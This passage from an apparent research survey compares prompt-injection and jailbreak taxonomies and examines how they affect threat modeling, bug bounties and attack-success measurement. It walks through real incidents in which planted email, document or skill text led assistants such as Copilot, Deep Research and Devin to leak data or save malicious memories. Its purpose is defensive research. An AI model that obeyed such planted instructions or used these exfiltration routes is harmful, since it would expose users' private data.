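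## Do mixed definitions mislead threat modeling?

To protect an assistant, a company needs to know who might attack it, who would be harmed, what they could lose, where the attack would get in and which control would stop it. The company can't answer most of these questions from the term "prompt injection" alone, because several of the surveys above use it for both case B and case C.

| Question | B: forbidden discount | C: email asks for a file |
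|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The customer using the assistant | An outsider who sent an email |
| Who is harmed? | The shop | The user |
| What is at stake? | The price of a sale | A private file |
| Where does the text get in? | The chat window | The inbox |
| What would stop it? | Software that checks every discount before it counts | A rule that the assistant can't send files to new addresses without approval |

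The user is the attacker in B and the victim in C, so the two incidents need different responses. Suspending the account where the attack took place would stop the customer in B, but in C it would lock out the person whose file was stolen.

The words "direct" and "indirect" distinguish the two kinds of prompt injection when authors use them. Iyer and colleagues use "prompt injection" without either word to mean only attacks through outside content. A team that copied their category into a threat model would plan for those attacks and might overlook direct ones.

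### Starting from the attacker or the control

Natanzi and Tang consider the term "prompt injection" insufficient because the attacker's text can come from the user, retrieved content, stored memory or a tool's output. Their table of seven attackers instead lists what each one can reach, the typical attacks and the relevant defenses. Against an attacker who can only type prompts, the defenses include refusal training, rate limits and abuse monitoring. Against an attacker who controls outside content, they include labels that record where text came from, lists of approved sources and minimal permissions for the assistant.

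B and C are in different rows of this table, and those rows share no defenses. The table also separates planted documents (case E) from planted training examples (case F), both of which many authors call poisoning. It is less helpful for C and D, which have the same attacker. None of the defenses listed for that attacker specifically addresses what an assistant saves. Natanzi and Tang recommend isolating memory in a separate table organized by lifecycle stage, so a designer needs both tables to cover D.

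Chu classifies attacks by where a control would go and how long they take to act. The scheme divides an agent into seven layers, including the underlying model, memory, tools and governance, and crosses them with four classes of delay between planting an attack and its effect. D has its own cell because it passes through memory and acts in a later session. Chu found no published defense for 7 of the 28 cells, and three of those seven have documented attacks.

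Chu classified the 116 papers alone and gives each cell's count a margin of plus or minus one, so a cell shown with no defenses might have one. Chu also argues, with a formal proof, that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This is a good reason not to expect an input filter to protect memory. But attacks on real products often cross several layers, which gives defenders several places to stop them.

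### Three leaks that began with an email

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can access a company's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organization's content, Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a path for sending data out. Aim Security's researchers got Copilot to fetch data from outside the email and encode it in a request that an attacker could observe, without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers.

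Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls the attack a prompt injection exploit in its title, but the official vulnerability record it cites is titled "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The first label describes how the attack began, and the second describes its result. Damianakis and Psounis use the PIAtlas classes to describe the wording of the email, which combined an instruction phrased to get past Copilot's classifier with a pretext for complying. All three descriptions are accurate, but none identifies the path by which the data left, even though closing that path would have stopped the leak.

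Two similar attacks got data out in different ways. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, in which a phishing email made it search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the user clicked. In ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email told ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to Gmail, to find sensitive data and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the request to that address came from the service itself, so a company monitoring its own browsers and computers might have seen nothing.

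All three attacks are indirect prompt injections that steal private data, but a defender can't tell from even this fuller label which control to use. Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. The same change would have blocked the link in the earlier Copilot attack, but it wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak, where the agent visited the address itself.

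### A document that changed an assistant's memory

Another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot closely resembles case D. As Chang and colleagues describe it, a user asks for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot writes the summary and then, because of an instruction planted in the document, asks whether the information was helpful. Whether the user's reply is positive or negative, Copilot saves a malicious instruction to memory, and that instruction influences later conversations.

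Like many ordinary injections, the planted text was visible, used plain language and came from an untrusted source. The attack depended on the saved instruction and on the condition that triggered the save. Because the user got a proper summary, checking whether Copilot had completed its task would not have revealed the attack. The saved instruction would have stayed in memory even if the document was later deleted.

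Chang and colleagues argue that to stop such an attack, a defender needs to control what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses it. A defender could ask for the user's consent, but the request would have to show exactly what the assistant is about to save. In this attack, the user did reply before Copilot saved anything, but was answering a different question.

### What a label for the text leaves out

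EchoLeak is one of the thirteen disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis classified. All thirteen manipulated the instruction itself, so the class for instruction manipulation can't distinguish them. Five also imitated a trusted source, and none needed more than three of the six PIAtlas classes. In one incident, which let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot, the attack text was a plain instruction in a source-code comment.

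Delivery, such as hiding text in a web page's comments or sending data out through an image link, was often the decisive part of an attack, but PIAtlas leaves it out. Damianakis and Psounis don't say how often delivery was decisive, but they acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't show where attackers put most of their effort.

The nine properties that Chang and colleagues use capture more of the surrounding system. They applied them to six incidents, including the Copilot memory attack, and chose the six to be different from one another, so the set can't show how common any property is. It does show how many different problems a defender could face under the name "indirect prompt injection":

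- Two web pages each gave the coding agent Devin part of an attack. One had it serve its files on a local web server, and the other had it open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately might miss the combination.
- An attacker added invisible instructions to a legitimate "skill", a set of instructions that a user can install for Claude. Since the user had accepted the skill as trusted, restrictions on untrusted sources wouldn't apply.
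- A spreadsheet cell made a model print a special sequence of characters containing customer data. The macOS Terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a network request. The model used no tool, so a check on its tool calls would have found nothing.

Even with nine properties, the scheme doesn't capture the decisive step in the spreadsheet attack, which was what Terminal did with the model's output. It records that the attack changed the content of the output rather than the agent's choice of actions, but it has no property for how data leaves the system. Chang and colleagues mention another scheme, *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, that records a "return channel".

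### What companies pay researchers to report

In bug bounty programs, companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, so a definition can decide whether someone gets paid. Google (2023) published a table of eligible AI bugs in October. By March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* put injections and jailbreaks in one category, "prompt attacks", but separated them largely by who was affected. An injection qualified if it changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it, or if it fed into decisions that directly affected other users. A jailbreak in the attacker's own session did not qualify. Backdoors and manipulated training data qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

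Microsoft and OpenAI make a similar distinction. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally excludes injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and Microsoft applies the same exclusion to Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party injections that hijack a victim's agent if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks from that program but occasionally runs private jailbreak programs for particular harms.

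Anthropic's public policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks and other issues with "model content and responses", and gives a separate email address for reporting them. Elsewhere, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a new safety system. The public policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a researcher who used a planted email to make Claude forward someone's file would have to guess whether that was an issue with the model's response or a vulnerability in the product.

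Case B doesn't fit well in any of these programs. It harms the shop, which isn't another user of the assistant, and the flaw may be in how the shop set up its system. A researcher would probably have to report it to the shop.

The clearest example of a confusing label comes from Google's next program, which *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced on October 6, 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gave two prompt injections as examples of qualifying bugs. One unlocks a door through Google Home, and the other sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker.

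The two reports are compatible if Google excludes injections that affect only what a model writes but pays for those that cause a listed harm. SecurityWeek's list of eligible attacks supports this reading, since it includes changing a victim's account and stealing data. But a researcher who read only that injections were excluded might not report an attack like case C.

The label could also affect the size of a reward. For a high-quality report of a critical flaw, the Copilot program lists $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, and $12,000 for "information disclosure". An attack like EchoLeak fits both. Microsoft limits the problem by paying the highest award a report qualifies for.

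### Vulnerability records and risk scores

A search for "prompt injection" in the titles of vulnerability records would miss EchoLeak, though one record isn't enough to estimate how many others it would miss. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The label isn't the reason for the difference, since both describe it as information disclosure that requires no action from the user.

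Overlapping labels are a bigger problem when someone ranks risks. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used the DREAD method to assess fifty attacks for the education sector. DREAD considers an attack's damage, how easily attackers can reproduce, exploit and discover it, and how many users it affects. They rated token smuggling (disguising words to get them past a filter), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks as critical.

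A single attack could fit all four entries. For example, a student might use disguised wording over several messages to override a tutoring program's instructions and get content the model would normally refuse. A school that treated the entries as separate problems could overestimate how much of its risk comes from what students type and spend too little on other threats.

### Do engineers need the labels?

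These incidents, bounty rules and risk scores illustrate how a label with mixed definitions could lead someone to choose the wrong control during threat modeling, but they don't show that this has happened. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same system with different taxonomies and comparing the controls they choose.

There is also a good argument that labels matter little to working engineers, who can trace where data goes and what an assistant has permission to do. Damianakis and Psounis, following Willison, describe a working assumption among practitioners that an agent is unsafe, however well its model behaves, if it can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and is able to send data out. An engineer can check for these three conditions without deciding what to call the attack. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and case C meet all three, and removing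 any one condition would prevent the theft.

Microsoft's severity ratings also depend more on an attack's effects than on its name. Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions without user interaction, and "important" if it requires some interaction, such as a click. It uses the same scale for "input perturbation", such as altering an image so that a model misclassifies it.

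But the three conditions test for data theft, so they don't flag case B, where no private data leaves, or the hotel recommendation in case D. Tracing data flows more generally would reveal D, but only if the engineer includes memory as a place where outside text can enter and later return. An engineer who thinks of injection as a single bad input could easily leave memory out.

Engineers also need shared terms when they rely on other people's work. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that a bounty program first needs a clear definition of a bug, and a common language for what the vulnerability is, what it affects and how severe it is. Paverd also co-wrote Chang and colleagues' taxonomy, so his comments aren't independent support for it. Still, even a team that has mapped every data flow in its email assistant may buy a detector for "prompt injection",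 and the map won't show which attacks the vendor means by that term.

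## How much of the problem comes from taxonomies and how much from other measurement faults?

Many published attack success rates would not be comparable even if researchers agreed on what "prompt injection" means, because they also differ in how many attempts they allow, how strong their attacks are and how they judge the responses. Experiments have shown that each of these differences can change a result by twenty percentage points or more. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the taxonomy alone, though simple arithmetic shows that changing the taxonomy can reverse a ranking.

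### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the statistical distinction between an *estimate*, the number a study reports, and an *estimand*, the quantity researchers want to know. In a drug trial, the estimate is the share of enrolled patients who survived, and the estimand is the share of all such patients who would survive on the drug. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would be a mistake no matter how many patients enrolled, because the estimands differ.

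For jailbreaking, they define the estimand through a threat model with three parts:

- *success criteria* (s), which decide whether a response R to a request Q counts as undesirable
- a *goal distribution* (D), which covers the requests an attacker might make and how likely each one is
- *conditions* (C), such as the attacker's access, information and resources

For a single attempt, the estimand is

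α = Pr[s(R; Q) = 1], with Q drawn from D under conditions C

or the probability that a request drawn from D gets an undesirable response. Researchers can't observe this directly. They use a judge, often another language model, in place of s, and a finite list of requests in place of D.

Two success rates are therefore comparable only if their estimands can be meaningfully compared (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate measures its estimand accurately (*measurement validity*). A study also needs a rule for *aggregation*, which turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because the rate usually counts goals reached, not attacks that worked.

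### Where a category definition enters

The definition of an attack category can change all three parts of the threat model.

| Part | What the definition decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which outcomes count | The forbidden discount in case B is a success if a jailbreak is any breach of the system prompt, but not if it must produce harmful output |
| Goal distribution | Which requests belong in the test | Damianakis and Psounis leave out lists of harmful requests that come with no application instructions to override |
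| Conditions | What the attacker can reach | Iyer and colleagues reserve "prompt injection" for attackers who work through outside content |

A taxonomy that sorts attacks by goal mostly affects the first two parts, and one that sorts them by channel mostly affects the third. Neither taxonomy determines how many attempts the attacker gets or how often the judge is wrong.

Comparing rates between categories is risky even when one team runs all the tests. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss studies that call a model more vulnerable to one kind of harmful request than to another. The studies don't calibrate the difficulty of the requests, so one set may be much harder for the model to handle than the other. The same objection applies to a claim that a model resists jailbreaks better than injections. Such a comparison is reasonable if both sets of requests reflect what people send to a deployed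 system, because the difference then describes how often each problem occurs in practice.

The framework covers attacks made through prompts or through settings such as the system prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues say that attacks on a model's weights or through fine-tuning need a different setup, so the framework would have to be extended to cover case F, which involves planted training examples.

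### The best of 392 responses

The clearest mismatch they found comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on a Llama 2 chat model. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, without disguising the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, using the same judge for both.

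For each request, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request. The first rate thus estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the second how often a single response does. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

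1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Both attacks are jailbreaks under almost any definition, so agreeing on the term would not have made the comparison fairer. A fairer test would have allowed GCG 392 attempts too, for example by trying 392 of the 500 suffixes it produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. This can happen because the same single-response rate can come from different distributions of success across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If each request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the rate is 20% with one attempt but almost 100% with 49.

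They also tested plain requests with no jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each of 160 requests from an earlier study. A smaller Llama 2 chat model gave at least one response judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

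The 83% may also be a poor measure of danger. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests are for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. This fault involves classification, but the category's definition wasn't to blame, because someone put harmless requests in a harmful category they didn't fit.

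Papers even use the same name for different aggregation rules. In one paper, "Top-1" counts a goal as reached if any of the attack's variants works. In another, it is the success rate of the single best variant across all goals. If ten variants each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

### More attempts and stronger attacks

The number of attempts also affects the measured success of planted instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests in which CAISI, a center within NIST, used AgentDojo to attack an agent running a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would almost guarantee success, so the 80% suggests that at least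 one task kept failing most of the time.

The strength of the attacks made a bigger difference. AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time on the benchmark's office-work tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks for development and the others for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, so neither figure describes current agents. Both the standard and the new attacks were indirect injections against the same model in the same benchmark, so a taxonomy that sorts attacks by channel would put them in the same category.

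### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose a judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes (its false positive rate). For single attempts, the success rate that a study should expect to report is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. The error rates in this table follow from the accuracy and scores in their example.

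| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it leans toward "success" on B. Someone who knew the error rates for each system could recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

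α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Studies rarely report these rates separately for each system, though. The choice of judge can also change which system looks safer. In one experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on one Claude model and 40% on another when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36%, respectively, when scored by a ChatGPT judge.

Judge errors inflate scores more when a study counts the best of many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses, so an attack could score 98% against a model that never complied.

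Errors by automatic judges seem to change how attacks rank in practice. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and, going by the paper's counts, agreed with the judge on only about 22%. On one small model, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate. It dropped to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

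The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced set of these responses and found them little better than chance. This is limited evidence against the judges, because the set contained only responses that had already convinced one judge and so left out plain refusals, which are much easier to classify. The correction for Best-of-N also ignores any real successes that the first judge missed.

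The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 standard text requests and had one judge model grade the same responses under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Among versions that differed only in surface wording, the largest difference was 20.1 points. Zhang had no human ratings to compare with, so the study doesn't show which version's grades are right.

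### When the scorer contains the definition

Some apparent judge error is disagreement about what to count. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's requests from its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale) and tested all 25 combinations of requests and scorer on 13 open models.

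Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, with median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099 respectively. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive because their sample is small. The effect is clearer in the extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions requests, where the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe and JailbreakBench's scorer marked only about 12% of the same responses that way.

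The first scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the second requires specific harmful details. In the framework's terms, these are different success criteria, so a shared definition of success could remove part of the gap. It wouldn't remove the kind of variation Zhang found, where the definition of harm stayed the same.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared categories that have the same name in different benchmarks. For fraud, the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29, compared with 0.69 between privacy and the other categories within a single benchmark. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on the benchmark than on anything the privacy tests had in common. This comparison is probably the closest published evidence of what happens when researchers use one word for different things. But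 it covers types of harm, not types of attack, and the benchmarks differed in their requests and scorers as well as their definitions.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has a similar limitation. It attributes about 59% of the variance in measured safety to models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, but the benchmarks differ in subject as well as method. The analysis also covers only five models and four benchmarks. Its estimate of how reliably a combined score would rank models has a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the ranking would be reliable.

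Large differences between models tend to remain despite these problems. In both Zhang's study and the one by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed order. Measurement faults are therefore most likely to mislead someone choosing between two similar systems.

### How a definition can reverse a ranking

An invented example isolates the effect of the taxonomy. Defense X lets through 5% of direct attacks and 40% of indirect ones. Defense Y lets through 20% of each. If d is the share of direct attacks in the test, a defense's overall rate is

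d × (direct rate) + (1 − d) × (indirect rate)

| Mix of attacks | Defense X | Defense Y | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% direct, 20% indirect | 12% | 20% | X |
| 57% direct, 43% indirect | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| 20% direct, 80% indirect | 33% | 20% | Y |

The judge is perfect here and every attack gets one attempt, yet the ranking still depends on the mix of attacks. Two testers could agree on every definition and still get different mixes because they collected different attacks. To isolate the effect of the definition, suppose they share one pool of 800 direct and 200 indirect attacks. The first tester counts the whole pool as prompt injection and reports 12% for X and 20% for Y. The second uses the term as Iyer and colleagues do, counts only the 200 indirect attacks, and reports 40% for X and 20% for Y. They therefore recommend different defenses based on the same set of responses.

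The choice of definition can't reverse a ranking if one defense does better on both kinds of attack and both defenses face the same mix. It also can't change Y's score, because Y lets through the same share of each kind. Its effect depends on how much a defense's results vary between categories. In Biswas's test, Prompt Guard 2's results for jailbreaks and typed injections were even further apart than X's two rates.

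The problem gets worse if each defense is tested on a different mix. Suppose defense Z lets through 10% of direct attacks and 45% of indirect ones, so it is worse than X on both. If Z is tested on the first mix in the table and X on the last, Z lets through 17% of attacks and X lets through 33%, so Z looks almost twice as good. This is Simpson's paradox, which *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) attributes to combining percentages from groups of different sizes.

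The right mix of direct and indirect attacks depends on the application. A public chatbot that reads no outside content faces only direct attacks, while an email assistant with one trusted user faces mostly indirect ones. Real-world counts would help, but they are partial. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 planted injections, but it does not measure how often people type attacks or send them by email.

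### A study that would isolate the effect

Searches of recent preprints found no study that varies only the classification of attacks while holding models, judges and attack budgets fixed. Iyer and colleagues come close, but they measure benchmark coverage, which depends on whether they count grid cells or attack types. They point out that merging their technique columns would also change coverage, though no regrouping could fill the empty row for attacks that disrupt a service.

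Researchers have built tests of this kind for image filters. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps the image the same but changes the policy so that the right decision flips, and a filter gets credit only if it decides correctly under both policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes training a filter under one policy and testing it under others with different categories. Both test whether a filter can follow a new definition. In a related test on text, Giarrusso and colleagues compare how well GPT-5 detects jailbreaks with and without their taxonomy in its instructions. None of the three studies measures how changing a definition alters the reported safety of an unchanged system.

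A study of that could work as follows:

1. Collect a varied pool of attacks, and record each one's text, source, channel and goal, along with any instructions the application already has.
2. Run every attack against every defense with the same model, settings and number of attempts, and keep all the responses.
3. Have people decide whether each response gave the attacker what the attack asked for.
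4. Have coders who haven't seen the results apply several published definitions of "prompt injection" to the pool.
5. Calculate each defense's success rate under each definition, and compare the rankings.

The responses and verdicts stay the same, so only the classification can alter the rates. However, a narrow definition leaves fewer attacks, and rates from small samples vary by chance, so the researchers would need to compare each result with those from random subsets of the same size. They could then swap the judge or allow 25 attempts instead of one, to compare the taxonomy's effect on the rates with that of other measurement faults.

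Some of the materials needed to answer this question exist. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) labels reproduced attacks separately by how the attacker searched for the prompt and by how the prompt packages the request. Chang and colleagues label an attack by what it is designed to do, so the label stays the same even if the agent behaves differently between runs. Otherwise, an attack's results could affect how it is classified. Hong and colleagues complained in 2025 that no earlier work combined a taxonomy of threats with tools that hold cost, knowledge and access constant, and they proposed machine-readable threat models to make this possible.

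The design would probably understate the effect, because it changes which attacks count but keeps one rule for success, and some definitions also change that rule. A second round could apply each definition's own success criteria to the stored responses. A fixed pool also can't show how a definition influences the attacks that people write. To test that, researchers could ask several teams to build benchmarks with the same budget but different definitions. They would need more than one team per definition to separate the effect of the definition from the skill of the team.

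## What must a taxonomy provide for results to be compared?

Computer security had a similar problem with incident reports in the 1990s. In 1998, Howard and Longstaff published a common language for security incidents, developed jointly by Sandia National Laboratories and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted people to be able to gather, exchange and compare incident information, and they chose a minimum set of high-level terms instead of a full dictionary. Lindqvist and Jonsson's *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (1997) classified intrusions by technique and result, using data from a realistic intrusion experiment. It introduced the term "dimension" into this kind of classification.

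### What the older work asked for

In this tradition, categories should be mutually exclusive (each item fits only one), exhaustive (every item fits somewhere), repeatable (different people classify an item the same way) and useful. CTOvision's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, a summary of Howard and Longstaff's work, lists mutual exclusivity first.

Exclusivity is also the requirement that attacks on LLMs most clearly violate. Most of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labeled belong to two or more of the six PIAtlas classes. If each template could have only one label, some classes would almost disappear from the counts. Obfuscation appears in 252 templates but is the only class in four of them, and a forced form of response appears in 391 but is the only class in three. Making each combination its own category wouldn't help much, because there are 631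 distinct combinations of classes and techniques, about one for every seven templates.

Exclusive classes do work when they are applied to pieces of text rather than whole attacks, as Damianakis and Psounis do. They compare this to the periodic table, where each element has one place, although a molecule can combine several elements. For example, a message might claim authority in ordinary prose and also contain a fake system tag. The claim is classed as a reason to comply, and the tag as an imitation of a trusted source. Only obfuscation can share a passage with another class, because it rewrites the passage's words.

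Iyer and colleagues keep the older requirement, designing their grid to be exclusive and exhaustive for the papers they collected. Exclusivity is hard to maintain in two of the grid's five empty cells, because an attack belongs there only if it gets past two defenses at once. For example, an image containing a request for the system prompt could be assigned to a column either because it gets past a text filter by being an image or because it then works by having the model treat outside text as an instruction.

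Allowing only one label per attack may also make a scheme less repeatable. When Iyer and colleagues compared two language models, the models' labels differed mainly on technique, most often over persuasion and obfuscation. An attack can use both, so in some of these cases both labels may have been correct.

Exhaustiveness is easier to achieve, but it is less useful than it seems. PIAtlas puts any injection that passes no other test into its class for instruction manipulation, so every injection has a class. An exhaustive list of categories also doesn't help someone who lacks the facts needed to choose one.

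Whether categories are useful depends on who uses them. Lindqvist and Jonsson took the system owner's point of view because they expected it to suit more people than a scheme for developers and vendors.

### Rules for changing a scheme

Damianakis and Psounis expect their taxonomy to change and set four tests for a new class. It must:

- work by changing a part of the attack text that no existing class covers
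- be impossible to describe as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works
- appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents
- have a kind of defense aimed at it that differs from the defenses for the existing classes

They would merge two classes if every technique in one also fit in the other, or if models turned out to handle both parts of the text in a single decision. The second condition would be hard to establish because it depends on how models process text rather than on anything a labeler can read.

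Most attacks that seem new fail the tests for a new class. Many-shot priming, for instance, fills a prompt with invented exchanges for the model to imitate. Damianakis and Psounis treat these as fabricated conversation turns, which already belong to the class for imitating a trusted source. An attack that works in a new way but has appeared only once is harder to place, because it doesn't fit an old class and doesn't yet qualify for a new one. The same is true of an attack that no defense targets yet. Defenders still have good reason to record both kinds of attack.

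Chang and colleagues set two conditions for adding a property. It must capture a distinction that the other properties can't fully express, and changing its value must matter to defenses, for example by changing what a defense has to observe or where it has to act. They suggest two possible additions: the medium of the attack (text, image or audio) and whether the attack spreads from one agent to another.

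Both sets of rules refer to defenses, which keeps out distinctions with no practical effect but ties the categories to today's defenses. If a future defense handled typed and planted text equally well, defenders would have less reason to separate them, though an investigator would still want to know who wrote the text.

Hong and colleagues set rules for experiments instead of categories. In 2025 they proposed machine-readable threat models, and the July 2026 version of their survey treats assumptions about threat, access and cost as metadata to record with every result. They describe an experiment as

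⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

where M is the model, A the attack, D the defense, S the set of test requests and J the judge. Each element includes its settings, such as the number of queries allowed or the judge's instructions. Their software also saves the prompts, responses, verdicts, running time and date. The date matters for commercial models, which a provider can change without notice.

Under the proposed rule, two results are directly comparable only when all five elements and the relevant settings match. Taken literally, this would allow comparisons only between repeats of the same experiment. In practice, a researcher comparing two defenses would change only the defense, D. The rule covers many of the measurement faults in the previous section, but it has no separate element for who supplied the attack text or when. Studies that include email attacks need such an element, although studies of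 typed jailbreaks can do without it.

### How well do labelers agree?

Repeatability is the one older demand that researchers can measure directly, but they report it in different ways. The simplest measure is the share of items to which two labelers gave the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this share for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

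A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *F1*, used earlier to score detectors, can also measure agreement between two labelers. It ignores cases where both say a label doesn't apply. *Micro-F1* pools the decisions about all labels before calculating F1.

The same decisions can look excellent or mediocre depending on how agreement is measured. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 attacks depends on a condition. Both say yes to five and no to 85, and each says yes to another five that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the attacks, but kappa is 0.44 and F1 is 0.50, because they mostly agree on attacks that plainly have no condition.

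| Work | Labelers | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Two experts, 115 attacks | 24 cells | 86.1% agreement, κ = 0.84 |
| Iyer and colleagues | The same | 507 end points | 70.4% agreement, κ = 0.70 |
| Damianakis and Psounis | A language model and one author, 300 records | 6 classes, several allowed | Micro-F1 = 0.97 |
| Damianakis and Psounis | The same | 34 techniques, several allowed | Micro-F1 = 0.92 |
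| Chang and colleagues | Four language models and human reference labels, 1,049 cases | Two values per property | Accuracy varies by property and model |

The main text of Iyer and colleagues' paper gives 86.1% and 0.70 in the same sentence, but 86.1% is the raw agreement for cells and 0.70 is the kappa for end points. Kappa is close to raw agreement at both levels because two people choosing among many options rarely agree by chance. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 13% for cells and 1% for end points.

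The two experts worked separately, but both reviewed labels that a language model had already proposed. One accepted the proposed label 92% of the time and the other 72%. Seeing the same suggestions probably raised their agreement. Agreement also varied by type of attack. They chose different cells for 6 of the 15 attacks that extract information and 4 of the 15 that disrupt a service. After they discussed their disagreements, 12 of the original 16 differences in cell choice remained.

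Damianakis and Psounis's 0.97 looks better, but a high score is easier to reach because almost every template manipulates the instruction, their most common class. Using the class shares they report for the 4,663 benchmark templates, a labeler who assigned only that class to every text would get a micro-F1 of about 0.68. Their result is well above that, but the one human labeler also helped design the scheme, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would apply the classes the same way. Two runs of the language model agreed at 0.99 for classes, which measures the model's consistency but not whether its labels are right.

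Chang and colleagues report accuracy separately for each property. All four models matched the reference labels perfectly on two properties, whether an attack comes in several pieces and whether it needs decoding, but only because fixed rules assigned those labels. The models differed more on judgments about meaning, such as whether an attack concerns the same topic as the user's task. The test left out whether the system trusts the source, because the benchmarks don't provide the facts needed to determine this.

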